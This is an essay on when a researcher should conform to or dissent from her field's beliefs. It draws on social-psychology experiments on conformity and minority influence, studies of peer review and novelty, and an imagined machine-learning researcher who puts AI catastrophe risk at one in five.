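# When to Conform and When to Dissent: How a Researcher Can Influence a Field's Beliefs

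## What does a researcher choose between when they disagree with their field?

Scientists can check only a small part of what their field takes for granted. They get most of their beliefs about the rest from colleagues, who also provide the jobs, grants and citations that reward good work. A researcher who concludes that the field is wrong about something therefore has to decide how far to trust their own judgement over their colleagues', and how much of the disagreement to voice. Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied how groups influence individual judgement. People who worry about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) have had to make the same decision in public as dissenters, meaning people who hold, and usually state, a view that most of their field rejects.

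An imaginary machine-learning researcher in mid-career has a permanent post and is well regarded by people who study how to train models. She disagrees with her colleagues on three matters. They compare training methods by running each one once on a standard test and reporting the higher score. She thinks many of the differences they publish are due to chance, and that nobody should claim an improvement without repeating the run several times. They rank job applicants by the number of papers at leading conferences, which she thinks favours people who write many small papers. She also puts AI risk (the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) at about one in five, while most of them would say less than one in a hundred. She would like to change her colleagues' minds on at least one of these.

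The disputes differ in how easily she could settle them. With some spare computing time, she could probably settle the one about repeated runs within a month. Evidence on hiring would take years to collect, and part of that dispute is about what a department's goals should be. No experiment she could run would settle how large the risk from AI is.

### Four ways to conform

A researcher who disagrees with her field could conform in several ways. She could believe what her colleagues believe, say what they say regardless of what she believes, or work on the topics they work on. She could also follow their customs by publishing in the same places, using the same vocabulary, citing the expected papers, and keeping an even tone in seminars.

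A person can do some of these without the others. If she keeps her one-in-five estimate to herself and works on image classifiers, her colleagues will see her as one of them. She could also give the estimate in every interview and keep working on classifiers. Or she could move her whole research programme to AI risk and write it up with the usual baselines, error bars and caveats, so that a reviewer finds only the conclusion unusual.

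Deference means changing one's own belief towards the group's because its agreement is evidence. Public conformity means saying or doing what the group expects, whatever one privately believes. Someone who agrees with the majority because of her own reading of the data is doing neither.

### The line-judgement experiments

The best-known evidence that people will contradict their own eyes to match a group comes from *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), by the American psychologist Solomon Asch. He put one male student at a time into a group of, usually, seven to nine others who were working for the experimenter. Everyone had to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The student sat second to last, so he heard nearly all of their answers before giving his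 own.

Thirty-seven students who judged the lines without a group made errors less than 1 per cent of the time. The 123 who faced the unanimous group made errors on 36.8 per cent of the rounds on which the group was wrong, but they varied widely. Twenty-nine never gave a wrong answer on those rounds, and six gave one every time. Asch took the resistance as seriously as the yielding, and complained that his colleagues had nearly equated social influence with submission.

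He also interviewed each student afterwards. Some of those who gave in had reasoned that so many people were unlikely to be wrong, and had stopped treating their own view of the lines as evidence. Others still saw the lines clearly but went along because they could not bear to disagree openly. A few seem to have complied without noticing.

The psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew this distinction in 1955 in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They defined informational influence as "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another", which in practice means the wish to fit in and avoid ridicule. Deference is a response to informational influence, while normative influence can make a person conform publicly without changing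 their beliefs.

To separate these two influences, Deutsch and Gerard repeated the line task with 101 students at New York University, using 24 rounds in which the group answered wrongly. Students who sat face to face with three confederates made an average of 7.08 errors by agreeing with them. In another version, students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, which was meant to hide who gave which answer, and the average fell to 5.92. Because most of the effect remained with the audience largely removed, Deutsch and Gerard inferred that the students were using the others' answers as information. The inference is a little shaky, because many of the students didn't realize their answers were anonymous.

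They then kept the partitions and offered theatre tickets to the groups that made the fewest errors. Errors more than doubled, to 12.47, even though the prize rewarded accuracy. Seven of the 15 students in this version mentioned, unprompted, an obligation to the others, and nobody did in the version without the prize. A research field resembles the groups competing for tickets more than a row of strangers, because its members share projects, funders and a reputation. But we can't use an experiment with lines to estimate the size of the effect in science.

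The best protection took little effort. Students behind the partitions averaged 1.37 errors instead of 5.92 when they wrote down their own answer before seeing the others', on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect. Writing on an erasable pad and wiping it after each round helped much less (3.90 errors). Deutsch and Gerard suspected that ink on paper felt like a public commitment even when it was private. The researcher with three disagreements could likewise write down her estimate of AI risk, with her reasons, before she asks anyone in the corridor for theirs.

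### What later studies found

The effect has been replicated, at a somewhat lower level. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants, and found that people followed the wrong majority on 29 per cent of rounds on average. The average was 25 per cent in experiments that used the original lines and live confederates. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s. It was higher in countries whose values put the group before the individual, and in the American experiments it was lower when the majority came from a group the participant did not belong to.

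Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, ran the task at the University of Bern with five confederates per group and 202 usable participants. The error rate was 33 per cent, close to the original. This is some evidence against a steady decline, though one Swiss sample cannot overturn a trend that Bond and Smith estimated from American ones. The rate fell to 25 per cent when participants earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, so the money deterred some conformity, but people still gave up small sums to avoid standing alone.

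Franzen and Mader also asked about politics, where no answer is correct. Seventy-two per cent of participants agreed that trade unions should have more power when the confederates said so, and 29 per cent did when the confederates said the opposite. Across five such questions the average gap was 38 percentage points. The statements were mild, and Franzen and Mader concede that the students may never have given them much thought. A settled conviction could be harder to shift. The result is still uncomfortable for the researcher's colleagues, since a machine-learning specialist who has spent ten minutes in total on AI risk is in much the same position as a student asked about trade unions.

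The evidence conflicts on how much conformity reflects a change in belief and how much only a change in what people say. When Asch let 14 students write their answers while the group spoke aloud, errors fell to 12.5 per cent, about a third of the usual rate. Yet Bond and Smith found no significant difference between experiments in which the majority would learn the participant's answer and those in which it would not. Only 14 of their 133 experiments hid the answer, and those differed from the rest in other ways too, so experiments that vary privacy within a single design deserve more weight. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) lists several such experiments since 2004 that found more conformity in public answers than in private ones.

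One of these, by Aramovich and colleagues in 2012, is closer to a real dispute than judging the lengths of lines. In it, 170 students discussed torture online. They conformed more in public than in private, but the majority also influenced the opinions they gave afterwards. Those with strong moral convictions were the most resistant in both cases. But people do not always act on their convictions. Capuano and Chekroun also list a 2022 Dutch experiment with 93 vegetarians and vegans, who avoided signing a petition for vegan food when the majority had refused to sign, though they presumably had not changed their minds about meat.

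People also conform more when the question is harder. In another variation, with 18 students, Asch changed the size of the majority's mistake. Students erred about a quarter of the time when the majority was wrong by three quarters of an inch, and 57 per cent of the time when it was wrong by a quarter of an inch. Live disputes in a research field are nearly all hard to judge, so the pull of the majority should be stronger there. Deutsch and Gerard suggested, but did not test, that a person who thinks the others find the question just as hard has less reason to treat their answers as information. Her colleagues' agreement about how to compare training methods comes from years of doing it, but neither their agreement about AI risk nor her own dissent has a similar record behind it.

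All these experiments measured how a group affects one person's answers, usually among strangers and within an hour. They did not measure choice of topic or manners, and the participants had no career to lose. They also don't show how a lone dissenter affects a group, which is what the researcher most wants to know.

### Being right and being heard

Listening to colleagues is fine if it helps a researcher track the truth, which means holding and stating beliefs that change with the evidence, whether or not they are popular. A researcher is tracking the truth if she lowers her estimate of AI risk because a colleague has shown her a flaw in her argument, but not if she lowers it to avoid awkwardness with colleagues. Habitual contrarians also fail to track the truth, because by rejecting whatever the field accepts, they let it determine their opinions.

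Truth-tracking concerns the speaker, but credibility, the weight others give to what a person says, depends on the audience and the subject. A researcher's colleagues might rewrite their training code on her advice but dismiss her forecast of catastrophe, while a panel of policy officials might take the forecast seriously and dismiss the coding advice.

The Overton window, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of positions a person can state in public without listeners dismissing them as extreme. It varies between groups. In her department, "repeat the run" is well inside the window, "stop counting papers" is near the edge, and "one in five" may be outside it. At an institute for AI safety, "one in five" would hardly surprise anyone.

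A little arithmetic shows why she cannot simply maximise both truth and credibility. Suppose a colleague puts AI risk at *b*, she tells him *s*, and he moves some fraction *w* of the way towards her, where *w* stands for her credibility with him on this subject. His estimate shifts by

*w* × (*s* − *b*).

Suppose a researcher tells a colleague that a claim has probability *s*, and he moves from his own estimate *b* towards *s* by a fraction *w* of the gap. He won't move if *w* is zero, even if she is right, or if *s* equals *b*, even if he trusts her completely. Between these extremes she faces a trade-off, because *w* may shrink as *s* moves away from *b*. For example, suppose he starts at 1 per cent and she believes 20 per cent. If she says 20 per cent and he gives her a weight of one tenth, he moves by 1.9 points. If she says 5 per cent and he gives her a weight of one half, he moves by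 2 points, but he now has a false idea of what she thinks. These weights are invented, and real listeners may not average this way, but she faces the same trade-off under any rule where larger departures reduce her credibility. Under any rule, moving him does good only if the truth lies in the direction she is pushing.

What she should do then depends on facts that the arithmetic doesn't settle. Can she raise *w* beforehand through years of competent, orthodox work? The psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed that group members can earn tolerance for deviance in this way, which he called idiosyncrasy credit. What would she lose by dissenting openly, and would a doctoral student lose more? How likely is she to be wrong? If people can voice only a few unusual views before others write them off (the informal notion of "weirdness points"), should she voice hers about repeated runs, hiring or AI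 risk? And if she softens her view, saying 5 per cent when she believes 20, will she ever get to say the rest?

Her colleagues may be making the same calculation. If several of them privately put the risk at one in five but publicly say one in a hundred, each will hear the others and think the field really believes the lower figure.

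## Does fitting in first earn a person the right to dissent?

Psychologists in the 1950s taught their students that leaders follow their group's norms closely, and that leaders have more freedom than anyone else to change them. Hollander (1958) argued in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* that both are true, but at different times. A member who follows the norms early on, and is good at what the group does, can later break rules that the group would have punished a newcomer for breaking. If this holds in science, the researcher with three disagreements was right to spend her first years on sound, orthodox papers, and she may now be able to talk about AI risk without being punished for it.

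### How a member gains and loses credit

Hollander described credit as the good impressions that a group's other members have built up of a person. He measured it by how far that person can depart from what the group expects of everyone before the others impose sanctions. A person gains credit through skill at the group's main activity, and also through qualities that have little to do with it, such as being good company or having a reputation elsewhere. Deviating from expectations uses up credit, and serious or repeated deviation uses up more. Early in someone's membership, meeting expectations helps to maintain credit, especially when the others can see that the person is contributing. A researcher would do this by using the usual baselines and citing the expected papers, while producing results that other people can use.

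Hollander assumed that a member in high standing loses less credit for a given offence than a marginal member does. Each person also has separate credit with each group they belong to, so a researcher may have plenty with people who train models and none with economists. Hollander thought that, in the America of his time, publicly supporting communism would soon use up a person's credit with society at large, and that growing a beard might ruin one fraternity member's standing but hardly affect another's.

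When the balance reaches zero, the others stop regarding the person as a member and may press them to leave. A 1951 experiment by Stanley Schachter, described in the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 - Conformity and Deviance*, produced a mild version of this within 45 minutes. Schachter asked discussion clubs to decide what to do about a juvenile delinquent. One confederate argued throughout for the option the club most opposed, another agreed with the club, and a third opposed it at first but later agreed. Members liked the persistent dissenter least and were more likely than chance to nominate that person for the lowly correspondence committee. Most clubs directed more and more talk at the dissenter, but clubs that were both close-knit and working on a relevant topic eventually gave up. The confederate who changed position did as well in the nominations as the one who had agreed from the beginning.

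As a person rises in a group, the others also relax some of the common rules for them and add new ones that go with the role. Hollander thought that a leader with enough credit could change the common rules but had much less freedom over the expectations of the role. A leader may even lose credit by avoiding risks if the group expects new ideas. He also thought a leader's standing was probably at risk unless the group believed that the leader sincerely wanted to belong. By this reasoning, colleagues might let a senior researcher say that machine learning could end in catastrophe, and might even expect her to have a view on where the field is going. They would be less forgiving if she stopped reviewing papers or seemed to despise the work.

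In Hollander's theory, credit earns a member tolerance, but he warned that even a member with plenty of credit may have no influence. The researcher's colleagues could stay friendly when she says "one in five" and still give her estimate almost no weight. She may also never use her credit, because in Hollander's scheme the wish to belong holds members back from using it. And since he defined credit by the amount of deviance a group tolerates, a person's credit can't explain why the group tolerates her. A proper test has to set the person's competence and early conformity beforehand and then observe how the group responds.

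### The competent rule-breaker

Hollander ran such a test in 1960 and reported it in *Competence and Conformity in the Acceptance of Influence*. He formed twelve groups, each with four engineering students and a confederate. The groups first agreed on procedures, such as speaking order, majority rule and how to share the winnings. In each of 15 rounds, a group had to agree on a choice and then learned how well it paid. The confederate recommended the right choice on all but four rounds, so he soon looked better at the task than anyone else. He also broke the procedures, for example by speaking out of turn or questioning majority rule. He did this only in the early rounds in some groups, only in the later rounds in others, and throughout or never in the rest.

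The groups followed his advice more often as the rounds went by and his record grew. They followed it less if he had broken the rules early on, but breaking them after a period of conforming only slightly reduced his influence.

The theory predicts this pattern, but twelve groups spread over several schedules of rule-breaking are too few to show how large the effect is. The effect may also be unreliable. Ralph Wahrman and Meredith Pugh repeated the experiment with some changes in 1972 and found the opposite. A competent man had more influence if he broke the rules early, although the others liked him less.

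The confederate in these experiments also broke only rules of manners. He never asked anyone to believe something they thought absurd, and after each choice everyone could see whether he had been right. He was like a brilliant experimenter who interrupts seminars. The researcher's situation is nearly the opposite, because her manners are fine and her colleagues object to her conclusion.

### Dissenting from the start

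The French psychologist Serge Moscovici thought an account like Hollander's could not explain how people with no standing sometimes change a group's mind. In his view, a minority persuades by taking a clear position and refusing to bargain over it. The refusal creates a conflict, and the others have to think about the minority's view to resolve it.

Moscovici's best-known evidence is an experiment he published in 1969 with Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux, which reversed Asch's line experiments by putting the confederates in the minority. Groups of six people judged the colour of 36 blue slides, and two confederates in each group called every slide green. The textbook chapter reports that 8.42 per cent of the other four members' answers were also "green", and that 32 per cent of these participants said "green" at least once. In another version, the confederates called only 24 of the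 slides green, and the share of "green" answers from the other participants fell to 1.25 per cent. These participants heard a third fewer "green" answers but gave about 85 per cent fewer themselves, so hearing the word less often cannot easily explain the difference.

In the 1969 study, more than nine answers in ten were still "blue", and two thirds of the participants never said anything else. The summary's claim that a consistent style "insures the adoption of their point of view" is therefore far too strong. Asch's unanimous majorities won far more agreement with a mistake that was about as obvious. Moscovici's dissenters also had each other, while a researcher may have to dissent alone.

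Afterwards, each participant sat alone and judged slides of an ambiguous blue-green. Those who had been in a group with a consistent minority were especially likely to call them green. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) proposed that people avoid giving the minority's answer in the group because it would make them deviants too, but that they also try to see what the minority sees, and this effort still affects their judgments when they are alone. In the terms used here, majorities tend to produce public conformity, while minorities can change beliefs without anyone saying so.

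Moscovici and Personnaz took this idea further in an experiment on after-images, the patches of complementary colour that people see after staring at something bright. They reported that a minority that called blue slides green shifted even the colour of the after-image, which would mean that the minority had changed what people saw. Other laboratories had trouble getting the same result, and Robin Martin's series of attempted replications in 1998 did not support it. The general pattern is better supported than this extreme version. Wood and colleagues (1994), in *Minority Influence*, pooled 97 experiments and found that minorities had the most effect on answers that people gave privately and that related only indirectly to the topic. The effect was less evident when people answered privately about the point at issue itself.

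A dissenter would find such influence hard to notice. Suppose the researcher gives a talk on AI risk and nobody changes their estimate. If the experiments are a guide, some listeners might later become more favorable to a related idea, such as testing models before release, without connecting it to her. She would conclude that the talk had no effect. But she could also use the same reasoning to convince herself that she had an effect when she had none, so an anonymous survey would be a useful check.

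Dissent can also harden opinion. In a 1992 experiment by Trout, Maass and Kenrick, also described in the textbook chapter, students read a case for compulsory final exams and were told that either most students or only a few supported it. When the exams would start in nine years, students found the case more persuasive if it came from the few. When the exams would start in one year, and so apply to them, students responded to the minority's case with more objections than agreement, and none changed their minds. This is discouraging for the dispute about hiring, since her colleagues were themselves hired for the number of papers they had published. It may be discouraging for AI risk too, if her colleagues take the argument as an accusation against their life's work.

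### Which order works better?

The experiments on minorities mostly leave Hollander's question open because of how psychologists defined a minority. Wood, Pool and colleagues noted in *Self definition defensive processing and influence* (1996) that definitions of an opinion minority often specify that its members have no special competence or status. Researchers did this to distinguish minorities from experts and political leaders who happen to hold unusual views. The 97 experiments are therefore mainly about people without credit. They show that such people can have some influence, but not how much more they would have had if they had earned credit first.

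Robert Bray, David Johnson and John Chilstrom compared the two strategies in *Social Influence by Group Members with Minority Opinions* (1982). In some groups, a dissenter went along with the others on the early problems and disagreed on the last one, as Hollander would advise. In others, the dissenter disagreed all the way through, as Moscovici would advise. Both strategies influenced the majority. Hollander's worked somewhat better in groups of men, and the two worked about equally well in groups of women.

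This is enough to reject the strong form of either theory. People can influence a group without conforming first, and a dissenter who has agreed with the group on other matters does not lose the influence that comes from consistency. But agreeing a few times in a single session is very different from building a reputation. The experiment doesn't show whether ten years of conformity earn a person more influence than one year, or whether credit from one subject carries over to another. The difference between men and women has no obvious explanation, and with samples this small it could be due to chance.

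Other findings suggest that the two strategies are less opposed than they look. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* describes a study in which a dissenter moved the majority by making some concessions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a minority must never compromise. It also describes a 1982 experiment in which straight people arguing for gay rights influenced a straight majority more than gay people making the same case. Listeners seem to give more weight to a dissenter whom they see as one of their own and who has no obvious stake in the conclusion. This fits Hollander's point about wanting to belong. By the same reasoning, a machine-learning researcher who worries about AI would have more influence on the field than a professional campaigner with identical arguments.

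A minority's influence also depends on the group's rules. In mock juries, the textbook chapter reports, the majority's opinion wins about 90 per cent of the time and the minority's about 5 per cent. *Active Minorities and Social Influence*, a thesis, found that a minority had most influence when the group had to be unanimous and the minority's position was close to the majority's. When the group did not need unanimity, a minority that close had the least influence of all. A research field almost never needs unanimity, so her colleagues can keep comparing single runs without ever answering her.

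### Who actually deviates

Hollander's theory is about what a group will tolerate. Sociologists have asked instead which members choose to deviate. One long-standing answer, restated in Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman's *Middle-Status Conformity* (2001), is that people in the middle of a status order conform most. People at the top feel secure enough to do as they please, and people at the bottom have little to lose because they have little hope of acceptance, but people in the middle could lose the place they have.

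Phillips and Zuckerman tested this on law firms in Silicon Valley and on stock analysts. Corporate law firms of middling prestige were less likely than those at the top or bottom to take on family law, which was considered beneath a corporate practice. Analysts of middling prestige were also less likely than those at the top or bottom to tell investors to sell a share, which annoys the companies that analysts depend on for information.

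Phillips and Zuckerman expected middle-status conformity only under certain conditions. Prato, Kypraios and colleagues (2019) explain in *Middle-Status Conformity Revisited* that the hierarchy must be stable enough for people at the top to feel safe, but loose enough that those in the middle could fall. People at the bottom must have another audience to turn to, because otherwise they have every reason to conform more. And the behaviour must be risky enough to make an insider look like an outsider, but not so discrediting that it would damage someone at the very top. Phillips and Zuckerman thought these conditions covered "a rather narrow range of contexts". Prato and colleagues complain that later scholars have mostly ignored the conditions and treated the pattern as a general law.

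Prato and colleagues proposed that it also depends on the status people inherit from their group. They collected the programmes of the 27 largest American symphony orchestras from 1918 to 1969, when the principal conductor chose what to play. They measured a conductor's conformity by how much he programmed composers whom other conductors had played often in the previous five years. They measured his achieved status by his recordings; the 100 conductors in the study had made 11,335 in total. They used nationality to measure inherited status, because Germany and Austria had produced Bach, Mozart, Beethoven and Brahms.

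Among German and Austrian conductors, those of middling achievement played the safest programmes. Among conductors of other nationalities, the least and most successful were the most conventional, and those in the middle took more risks. Prato and colleagues suggest that a successful conductor from elsewhere expected closer scrutiny and wanted to avoid it, while an unsuccessful one was trying to survive in the profession. The study did not measure what the conductors felt, so this is a plausible interpretation rather than a finding. Nationality is also an imperfect measure of inherited status here, because so much of the standard repertoire was German or Austrian. A conductor from Vienna who left that music out was departing from what he grew up with, unlike one from Boston.

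Even so, the result undercuts the advice to wait until one is eminent before dissenting. Eminence seems to free some people to dissent and make others more careful. Prato and colleagues also mention more recent work in which high-status people attract harsher punishment than others do, once an audience agrees that what they did was illegitimate or a betrayal. The leniency Hollander described toward members in good standing may therefore extend to eccentricity but not to betrayal. Whether "one in five" counts as eccentricity or betrayal would depend on the department.

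The researcher has a permanent post and a good reputation but is not famous, which puts her close to the middle in status. If the original pattern holds for her field, she is at the stage where dissent feels most dangerous, and a doctoral student who can move to an AI safety institute may speak more freely than she does. How dangerous dissent feels to either of them may not match what they would actually lose.

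Gomila and Paluck (2020), in *The Social and Psychological Characteristics of Norm Deviants*, studied people who choose to deviate from a norm. Most Princeton University students in their last two years join an "eating club" for meals and parties (73 per cent belonged to one in 2016). Anyone can join, because some clubs accept everyone and the university increases financial aid to help cover the cost. Gomila and Paluck surveyed 408 students in the semester when they had to decide, and later surveyed 212 of them again. Those who stayed out felt less attached to Princeton and reported a longer history of breaking with their groups and feeling different from them. They paid less attention to how others expected them to behave, but they did not see themselves as more rebellious, and their personalities were otherwise much like those of the students who joined.

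Deviance seems to be more a habit among people who never felt fully at home than something insiders do once they have earned acceptance. The survey doesn't show whether feeling different led to the earlier deviance or came from it, and a student who eats elsewhere is not trying to change anybody's mind. Gomila and Paluck do, however, cite earlier research which found that people who identify strongly with a group will criticise a norm they believe is harming it, while those who identify weakly tend to keep quiet or drift away.

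### From an hour to a career

The experiments on credit lasted minutes, among strangers who would never meet again. In a scientific field, credit would have to last for decades, and the people who granted it would retire. The students who replaced them would know the researcher mainly by her papers and by what she was saying now. If she waited twenty years to mention AI risk, many of the colleagues who had seen her good judgment might have left. But papers record competence more durably than a run of good guesses in a laboratory, and people who never met her can read them.

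The law firms, analysts and conductors are a better match. They had reputations to lose and made real choices over years, and the conductors worked with a canon much as scientists do. But these studies compared people of different status, which is only part of what Hollander meant by credit. They did not compare how colleagues received dissent from someone who had conformed for a decade with how they received the same dissent from an equally able person who had never conformed. Without that comparison, competence could be the whole explanation. A researcher whose results hold up may get a hearing whether or not she has conformed.

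Competence probably does help, but there is less evidence that conformity adds much to it. How much competence helps also varies across the three disagreements. Her record of training models is directly relevant to whether to repeat a run, slightly relevant to whom to hire, and only partly relevant to whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Her credit is therefore likely to help most in the dispute about repeated runs, where she needs it least because she could settle the question by experiment.

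## What does open dissent cost a researcher, and who can best afford it?

In *Even When Contrarians Win, They Lose*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that when a field comes to accept a dissenter's view, it more often rewards someone who kept quiet until the view was safe than the dissenter who was right early. If he is right, a researcher who accepts the penalties for dissent in the hope of a later reward is making a bad bet.

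### Two researchers at a fork

Hanson imagined two people choosing between a standard view and a contrarian one. The first takes the standard view, so the people who hand out jobs and grants welcome him slightly more. He makes more useful contacts, and over the years he gets somewhat better posts and publications. The second takes the contrarian view early in his career and puts most of his energy into it. After one to three decades, the field starts to agree with him.

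At this point the cautious man may move into the newly respectable area. A department or funder that wants to join the trend early then has to choose between him and the contrarian. The contrarian published first and knows the subject better, but the cautious man has more prestige and can explain the work in terms the rest of the field understands. If he is chosen the first few times, his advantage grows, because better journals publish his papers, more people cite them, and reporters and students seek him out. If his methods differ from the contrarian's, people start to see his as the important ones, and colleagues may decide that he was the real innovator and the contrarian got lucky.

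Suppose that in ten years most machine-learning researchers take AI risk seriously, and the dissenter's university creates a chair in the subject. By Hanson's reasoning, the university might well give the chair to a colleague who spent the decade working on image classifiers and never mentioned AI risk.

Hanson therefore separated credit, which is recognition as the source of an idea, from influence, which is causing others to believe it, and he gave nearly opposite advice for each. Someone who wants credit should build a conventional career and ignore unorthodox ideas, without attacking them in print, where the quotes might be embarrassing later. Late in that career, they should pick an unorthodox idea that is about to succeed, rename it, vary the methods and disparage the people who thought of it. Hanson was describing, with some bitterness, what brings credit. Someone who wants influence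 should take up the contrarian view early and stay fairly conventional in other ways. Hanson thought influence was easier to get than it seems, and credit harder.

As evidence, Hanson says that similar things happened, to varying degrees, to eight people, including the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, the physicists Hugh Everett and David Deutsch, and himself. The list has no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how often contrarians who turn out to be right lose the credit. Some of the people on it also did rather well. Engelbart won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1997, and Deutsch shared a Breakthrough Prize in physics in 2023. Hanson accounts for famous contrarians by saying that most had powerful backing all along. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to refute.

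The early contrarian's case offers even less evidence about influence. A field may adopt his view because of new data, in which case he had neither the credit nor the influence. To know whether he influenced the field, we would need to know what it would have believed without him.

Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the American housing market before it collapsed, had few of the social skills that attract credit. One reader who commented on the essay thought people recognised him as one of the first only because his profitable bets had left a record. A researcher can't usually bet on her theories, but she can publish a dated forecast, which may partly make up for a lack of those skills.

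### How reviewers and readers treat novel work

A proper test of Hanson's story would follow matched pairs of researchers for decades. The best large studies instead measure how reviewers and readers respond to novelty, which is easier. Novelty is an imperfect proxy for dissent, because a paper can combine ideas in a new way without contradicting anyone.

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at an American medical school. They collected 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease and asked 142 researchers to score 15 each, assigned at random, from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals. A librarian gave each proposal standard subject keywords, and the team measured its novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in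 the published literature. They estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, other things being equal.

That is a large penalty, about the size of the standard deviation of the scores, but it depends heavily on the adjustments behind it. The estimate comes from the 689 scores for which Boudreau and colleagues had the applicants' publication records, and it adjusts for those records, for topic and for features such as length. Without any adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. The penalty also fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, a little extra novelty raised the score. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel proposals really were less promising.

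Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, with a gap of about a point between the nearest and the most distant. The experts nearest to a topic did not penalize novelty detectably more than the others did, as they might have if they were protecting their territory. Boudreau and colleagues think it more likely that experts notice more faults, and that everyone misjudges ideas that don't fit what they already know.

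Journal editors seem more receptive to novelty than these grant reviewers were. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues examined 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals Cell and Cell Reports, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. The University of Michigan reported in 2022 that editors were more likely to accept the more novel manuscripts, even when reviewers were similarly enthusiastic about less novel ones. An earlier version of the study compared a leading life-science journal with a middling one. Editors at the leading journal accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 18.5 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, while those at the middling journal showed no clear preference.

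These manuscripts described largely complete research, so their authors had already found the money and time to do it. The novel work that did well was also well situated in the existing literature, according to Jared Wadley's article on the study. This is encouraging for a researcher who writes up an unusual conclusion with the usual baselines and citations. However, Information Matters' *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process* (2022) describes evidence from about 700,000 publications that journals take longer to handle novel papers.

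Readers also take longer to recognise novel work. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tracked citations to 661,643 papers from 2001 for 15 years. They scored each paper's novelty by counting the combinations of journals in its reference list that no earlier paper had made, giving more weight to combinations of less closely related journals. They classed the top 1 per cent in each field as highly novel. These papers had 57 per cent higher odds of being among the most cited 1 per cent than similar papers with no new combinations, but were also somewhat more likely to be among the least cited tenth.

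In the first two years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than conventional ones to be among the most cited, and they pulled ahead only from the fourth year. Their odds of being highly cited in other fields were 95 per cent higher than those of conventional papers, but they never gained a significant advantage in their own field. They also appeared in journals whose impact factors (a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited) were about 17 per cent lower.

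The delay fits Hanson's story better than the eventual citations do, because researchers did cite the novel papers themselves, and not only the work of people who arrived later. But Wang and colleagues tracked papers rather than careers, and an author may have left science before the fourth year. They also counted a new combination only if another paper reused it within three years. This was meant to exclude trivial combinations, but it probably also excluded some serious ideas that nobody took up, which would make novelty look safer than it is.

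An older experiment came closer to measuring the penalty for an unwelcome conclusion. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a manuscript with identical methods but different results. The reviewers judged it more harshly when the results went against their theoretical views. The experiment was small and covered one area of psychology, but because the methods were identical, it separates the penalty for a conclusion from the penalty for unusual or careless work.

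### Keeping out of the way

Reviewers' scores don't capture the full penalty for dissent, because researchers who expect a bad reception don't submit anything. To look for this effect, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared the small subfields where these scientists had worked with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

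After a star's death, the number of papers in the subfield by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and their papers drew on different literature. The increase was greatest among papers that went on to be very highly cited, with the number in the top 1 per cent by citations rising by about 38 per cent.

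In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that assess grants for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, and three others edited journals, so few could have used those positions to keep outsiders out. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders were instead put off by the prospect of challenging such an eminent scientist. Consistent with this, entry by outsiders rose more after a star's death when the star had been more eminent. It also seemed to rise less when the star's collaborators held influential positions, though that evidence is weaker.

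So the outsiders may have stayed away because they expected the star to oppose them, even though the star would never have done so. Or they may have stayed away not out of fear but because they saw little point in working on a problem while someone so good was already working on it. The newcomers also did not generally overturn what the subfield believed. The study is good evidence that powerful people affect who works on what, but only indirect evidence that they suppress dissent.

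Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, asked 470 professors about ten conclusions that many in their field regard as taboo. Those who were more confident that the conclusions were true said they censored themselves more. Judging the field's opinion by what people say openly would therefore underestimate support for these conclusions. Almost all the professors worried about social sanctions if they said what they believed, yet most opposed punishing colleagues for reaching conclusions that others found morally objectionable.

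The professors' fear may have been excessive, but it may also have been reasonable, because a handful of hostile colleagues can make someone's life difficult even if the majority disapproves of their hostility. The taboo conclusions were also morally charged, and few people would be as afraid to ask colleagues to repeat a run.

### Taking a side in public

A scientist who calls for a policy change takes a different risk from one who makes an unpopular factual claim. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues tested how the public responds to scientists who call for policy changes, in an experiment that one of them describes in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*. They showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of several Facebook posts by him, which ranged from plain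 information to support for a specific policy.

ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reported in 2017 that Wilson's credibility suffered in only one of the six versions, in which he called for more nuclear power plants. People were not simply punishing him for endorsing a policy, because his credibility was unharmed when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. None of the posts significantly affected trust in climate scientists as a whole.

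In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues also varied the topic. The scientist in their study talked about flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather, and either gave only information or also recommended a controversial or uncontroversial solution. Recommending a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. It mattered whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

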